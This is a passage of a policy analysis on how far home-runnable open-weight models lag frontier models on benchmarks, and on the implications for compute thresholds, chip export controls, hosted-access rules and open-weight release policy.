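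The frontier's trend of 14 points a year gives about the same answer. When Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, the highest-scoring frontier model in Epoch's table was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6, almost 12 points ahead. At that rate, the frontier takes ten months to gain that much. The best open model of any size in the table, Kimi K2.5, scored only about 3 points higher than Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The other three lags are minimums, because an earlier frontier model might already have reached the small model's score. For Qwen3.8 27B, the true lag is probably not much longer than the minimum. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 55 on version 4.1 of the index and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, a score of 46. If GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, had already reached Qwen3.8 27B's score of 52, the lag would be about five months. Qwen3.8 27B was also unusually strong for a small model. Willison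 noted that it came within a point of GLM-5.2 and of an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters.

Small models then seem to have stalled for a few months. The best measure of this is Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which was designed to keep one scale over time. On 20 November, Nanbeige4.3-33B led Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* with 306, only three points above August's Qwen3.8 27B. Over roughly the same period, the frontier rose from at least 337 (Claude Fable 5.1, at the start of September) to 368 (Claude Fable 5.2). The lag between frontier models and those that run on consumer GPUs therefore probably grew that autumn.

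The index is not perfectly stable, though. By early December, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* listed the same Nanbeige model at 299, down seven points in about two weeks and just behind Inkling 2 Mini and the new Qwen4 35B A3B at 300. A change of that size makes small differences meaningless, but it can't account for the gap of more than 60 points to the frontier.

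The 2026 scores are compatible with Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months, though one strong release in August may have lagged by less than 6 months. The scores are too patchy to show whether the average lag has changed since 2025. Like the original estimate, they don't account for the precision lost at 4 bits.

Estimates of the home lag can be much longer if they define the hardware or the match differently. Epoch assumed a top gaming card. An 8 GB card could hold K2 Horizon 7B, whose weights take about 3.5 GiB at 4 bits. That model scores 256 on the December Progress Index, slightly above Gemma 4 31B at 253, but it may have arrived as much as seven and a half months later. Gemma was almost a year behind o3 on the ECI. Adding the two delays suggests that the owner of a small card could be up to 19 months behind the frontier, although the delays come from different indexes.

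The estimate depends at least as much on how a match is defined. Epoch counts a small model as caught up when it scores high enough on one measure, and on a composite index, strength in agent work can make up for weak factual recall. If a match were required on every ability, Qwen3.5 27B would not have caught up with GPT-5, because it trails by 32 points on AA-Omniscience.

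## What does the finding mean for open-weight rules and compute controls?

In December 2025, Epoch AI drew a policy conclusion from its finding. Capabilities that appear at the frontier, it wrote, are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which complicates regulators' options. Epoch didn't spell out the reasoning, but the conclusion seems to need five premises:

1. Home-runnable models match the frontier's scores within a year.
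2. A model that matches the scores also has the abilities that worry regulators.
3. Developers will keep releasing the weights of such models.
4. The people who want to run them can get the hardware.
5. Nobody can restrict a model once it runs on a private computer.

The timing holds up reasonably well, although LM Arena's average lag was slightly over a year and private tests might add several months.

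It is less certain that abilities reach consumer GPUs as quickly as benchmark scores do. Epoch wrote of "any capabilities", but at a given size, newer models recall obscure facts no better than older ones. Nobody seems to have measured how long dangerous abilities in particular take to reach consumer GPUs, and the nearest evidence concerns a larger model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis (Zhang, 2026), reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model when OpenAI tested practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. At 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b's weights take about 60 GiB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. If such knowledge depends heavily on recall, models that fit on one card could take much longer to reach the same level.

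Some crimes don't need frontier abilities. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) simulated the computing power needed for disinformation botnets, sexual extortion schemes, voice-cloning fraud and similar campaigns, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware. The lag hardly matters for these, because the models people can already run at home are good enough.

The supply of open weights looked fairly secure in 2025. Between February and July, the GPQA-Diamond record among models in Epoch AI's data that can run at home passed from a university-led team to LG AI Research, Alibaba, Microsoft and then LG again. Without Chinese developers' models, the best scores in the data on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro would be unchanged, while the best Artificial Analysis index score would fall from 53 to 51 and the best LM Arena rating from 1,382 to 1,363. This comparison understates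 China's influence, since other developers learn from Chinese models and methods, but no single government could have stopped the supply by restraining its own companies.

Epoch overstates how many people have the hardware to run these models. It describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, but its estimate assumes a graphics card that costs up to $2,500, and far fewer people own one. Those with an 8 GB card may be up to 19 months behind the frontier. People can rent a suitable card, but the rental company can refuse them.

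Open-weight models are "unrestricted" in the sense that users can remove the developer's safeguards quickly and cheaply, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But a developer can impose a limit that is harder to undo by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Criminal law also applies to users.

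The finding still supports the weaker conclusion that much of what frontier models can do on exams and agent tasks will probably be available to owners of a good gaming computer within about a year, as long as several developers keep publishing weights.

### A figure that gets misquoted

Zhang says open-weight models in general lag the frontier by six months to a year, citing Somala and Emberson, and adds that the 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated the figure. But Somala and Emberson measured only models that fit on one gaming GPU.

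*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a different figure, based on different Epoch work. Its chapter on open-weight models puts the leading closed models "less than one year ahead" of the leading open ones. A chart caption there gives a lag of approximately one year and cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers models of any size. Neither passage gives a figure of six months. The caption is also hard to reconcile with Epoch's October 2025 estimate of about three months, which used the same index. Zhang's reference for the 2026 report also links to a paper from January 2025, when the first edition came out.

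Other papers have kept the figures separate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, uses Epoch's older range of 5 to 22 months for open models in general.

The mix-up matters because the two lags apply to different people. A state weapons program can buy servers, so it can use the best open model of any size, which is three to seven months behind the frontier by recent estimates. Someone with one gaming card has to wait for a smaller model. In the thesis, Zhang asks developers to specify which attackers they have in mind and how much money those attackers have. The relevant lag depends on the answer.

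### Controls on training

Many AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Qwen3-32B shows where a home-runnable model falls. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about four more. The model has 32.8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's technical report gives 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 series. If the 32B model saw all of them, its training took

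6 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risks, applies above 10^26 FLOP. Qwen3-32B would have needed about 51 trillion training tokens to cross the European threshold and more than 500 trillion to cross California's.

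Sparse models take even less compute to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so training it on the same data would take roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth as much. Yet its July 2025 version had the best score on two of Epoch's four measures among models that can run on a consumer GPU.

Proposals for international agreements set very different limits on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, lists four proposals that would ban training outright above a certain amount of compute.

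| Rule or proposal | Line (FLOP) | Qwen3-32B, about 7 × 10^24 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 7 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for "general-purpose" models | 10^23 | Above | Above |
| Ban proposed by Scher | 10^24 | Above | Below |
| Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Below | Below |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | Below | Below |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Below | Below |
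| Bans proposed by Miotti and by Aguirre | 10^27 | Below | Below |

Scher's proposal would also require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, so it would still cover the sparse model. The proposal would ban post-training (training that adapts a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP. But fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's outputs took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP per pass over the data, less than a hundredth of that limit.

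Both Qwen models would count as general-purpose AI under the lowest European threshold. According to the Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), providers of such models need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Those duties have little to do with dangerous abilities.

Under the EU's way of counting, a small model could pass 10^25 FLOP if it trained on enough synthetic data, meaning text that another model writes. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include the compute they use to generate that data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. For Qwen3-32B, a 72-billion-parameter model would have had to write about 20 trillion tokens, more than half of the training data, to bring its total to 10^25 FLOP. For the R1 distillation, R1 uses 37 billion parameters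 per token, so writing the roughly 4 billion tokens of examples took a negligible 3 × 10^20 FLOP or so.

The compute count for a distilled or quantized model includes the original model's compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer therefore can't take a model out of the general-purpose category just by shrinking it. Even if the same method applied to the systemic-risk threshold, the R1 example would fall below it, because the base model behind R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Qwen2.5-32B took 3.5 × 10^24, for a total of 6.8 × 10^24. A developer who distills another company's closed model also usually has no way to know how much compute went into it.

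The European threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its dataset. The law can therefore cover a small model with dangerous abilities, but only if someone notices the model first.

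Limits on the largest training runs could still indirectly slow the models that people can run at home, because those models follow the frontier. If the frontier stopped advancing, developers of small models would have no newer abilities to copy. Small models would probably keep closing the existing gap, however, since most of their progress has come from getting more capability from each parameter.

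### Controls on chips

Since October 2023, the US has barred shipments of the RTX 4090 to China. It later blocked the RTX 5090D, a version of the 5090 that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market, according to Asia Times. Nvidia then made the RTX 5090 D v2, which has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 GB and complies with the US rules. But in May 2026 the Chinese customs authority told importers that it would not approve the card, as Peddie reports in *Second best not good enough, says China*.

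The US has meanwhile relaxed its policy on some much more powerful chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Gaming cards fall far below the performance limits for this review, which the law firm Morgan Lewis sets out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a seller of RTX 5090s might also qualify for it. However, BIS gave only data-center chips as examples.

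On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced computing items to companies headquartered in China, including their offices abroad. The guidance defines these items by control category and doesn't name products, but the RTX 4090 and 5090 very probably still need a license for China. In the US, Europe and most other markets, anyone can buy either card in a shop.

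Cutting a card's memory from 32 GB to 24 GB does little to stop people from running small models, since the best ones that fit in 24 GB score almost as well as the best that fit in 32 GB. Chip controls matter more for training, because even small models are trained on large clusters.

How much export controls slow down training is disputed. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that they can't by themselves prevent highly capable models, citing R1, which DeepSeek developed under US restrictions. Gomes also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Both examples show that the controls leak, but not how good Chinese models would have been without them, so the controls may still have lengthened the lag.

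### Controls on hosted access and on releasing weights

A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. But a banned user can switch to a model that runs at home, which needs no account and keeps no logs. The company's controls therefore mainly limit access to abilities that small open models haven't matched yet. Blocking mass collection of a model's answers can also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder, though nobody knows by how many months.

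Gomes argues that strict access rules push people towards less visible alternatives. One piece of evidence is a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But those were public tools, many of them hosted by large companies. The survey shows that people ignore workplace bans, but it doesn't show that they move to models on their own computers.

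The decision to release weights is the last point at which anyone can reliably keep a model off home computers. Hosting sites can remove a model later, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual users, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. Withholding a large model's weights can slow small models too, since R1 improved models a fraction of its size. (A developer can also distill from a hosted model, but its owner can object.)

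Withholding a model's weights only works if other developers also withhold theirs. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the best small models from LG and Alibaba scored within three points of each other on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the Artificial Analysis index, so home users would have lost very little if either company had withheld its model.

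### If controls only buy time, is the time worth having?

If frontier abilities keep reaching home computers, controls on frontier models can only delay the spread of those abilities. People who favor controls can accept this, because delay may be their goal. It could give a software company time to fix the flaws that a new model can find before small models can find them too. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic gave selected organizations access, and those organizations have a year's head start if a model that runs on a home computer takes a year to match Mythos.

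Whether a year is enough depends on the threat. Developers can often patch a program within weeks, although many users install the patch much later. Getting every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders could take far longer. Bengio and colleagues list both kinds of measure among the ways to make society more resilient, but find little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-enabled attacks.

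Home users are also limited in how many tasks they can run at once. With Qwen3-32B loaded, an RTX 5090 has about 11 GiB left for the KV cache, enough for two answers of 32,768 tokens at once. Running 10,000 such tasks in parallel would take 5,000 cards, which would cost about $12 million and amount to a data center. Newer designs weaken this limit. Qwen3.6-27B needs only 1 GiB of cache for an answer of the same length, so a card could hold about 14 tasks and the cost would fall below $2 million. Puri's simulations also suggest that many harmful campaigns can run at a far smaller scale.

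The length of the delay depends on which developers publish weights, how many chips they can get and how freely they can distill stronger models, all of which governments can influence. Epoch measured a delay of 6 to 12 months under the policies of 2023 to 2025.

### Positions on open-weight release

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models and not restrict them for the time being. The recommendation came before R1 and Epoch's consumer-GPU estimate, and President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025. Monitoring still fits the finding, however. If small models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, regulators can test frontier models to learn roughly that far ahead what people will be able to run at home. Regulators would also need a plan for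 when a test reveals a dangerous capability, and according to Zhang, governments have no clear mechanism for acting on such a warning.

The UK AI Security Institute concentrates on what developers can do before release. Its researchers consider two methods especially important, filtering the training data and auditing the model with full access to it. In work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found that filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. In the audit, the auditors modify the model as an attacker might and measure the worst result. Both methods work for a model of any size. The institute also lists releasing a model in stages and, for high-risk systems, withholding the weights.

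Özcan and colleagues want a graded approach to openness, in which a developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They want policymakers to treat advanced models separately from the many harmless ones. They use size as a rough guide, but note that it is no longer a perfect measure. The home lag makes size an even poorer guide, since a 32-billion-parameter model can match the exam scores of a much larger one within months.

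Gomes thinks restricting access can reduce safety. Most countries can't train frontier models, and open weights let them adapt AI locally without sending data to a foreign company. If they lose that option, Gomes expects them to turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised tools or providers outside Western rules. Gomes instead proposes building checks into the computing hardware, such as chips that can prove what they have run, under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This seems better suited to data centers than to homes, because millions of gaming cards without such checks are already in use. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware is a problem for the plan.

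Developers of frontier open-weight models also have their own risk framework. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They count privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights, and both benefits are greatest when a model runs at home. They want dangerous abilities to trigger safety measures at a lower level than for closed models, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw published weights.

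They also think the computing power needed to serve the largest open models is a barrier to misuse by all but well-resourced attackers. A model that runs on a home computer removes that barrier, yet it may fall outside the framework, which covers only open models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the current frontier. That scope makes sense if the main danger is being first to a capability. But if risk depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, a small model that is a year behind can be as dangerous as the earlier frontier model it matches, and many more people can run it without supervision.
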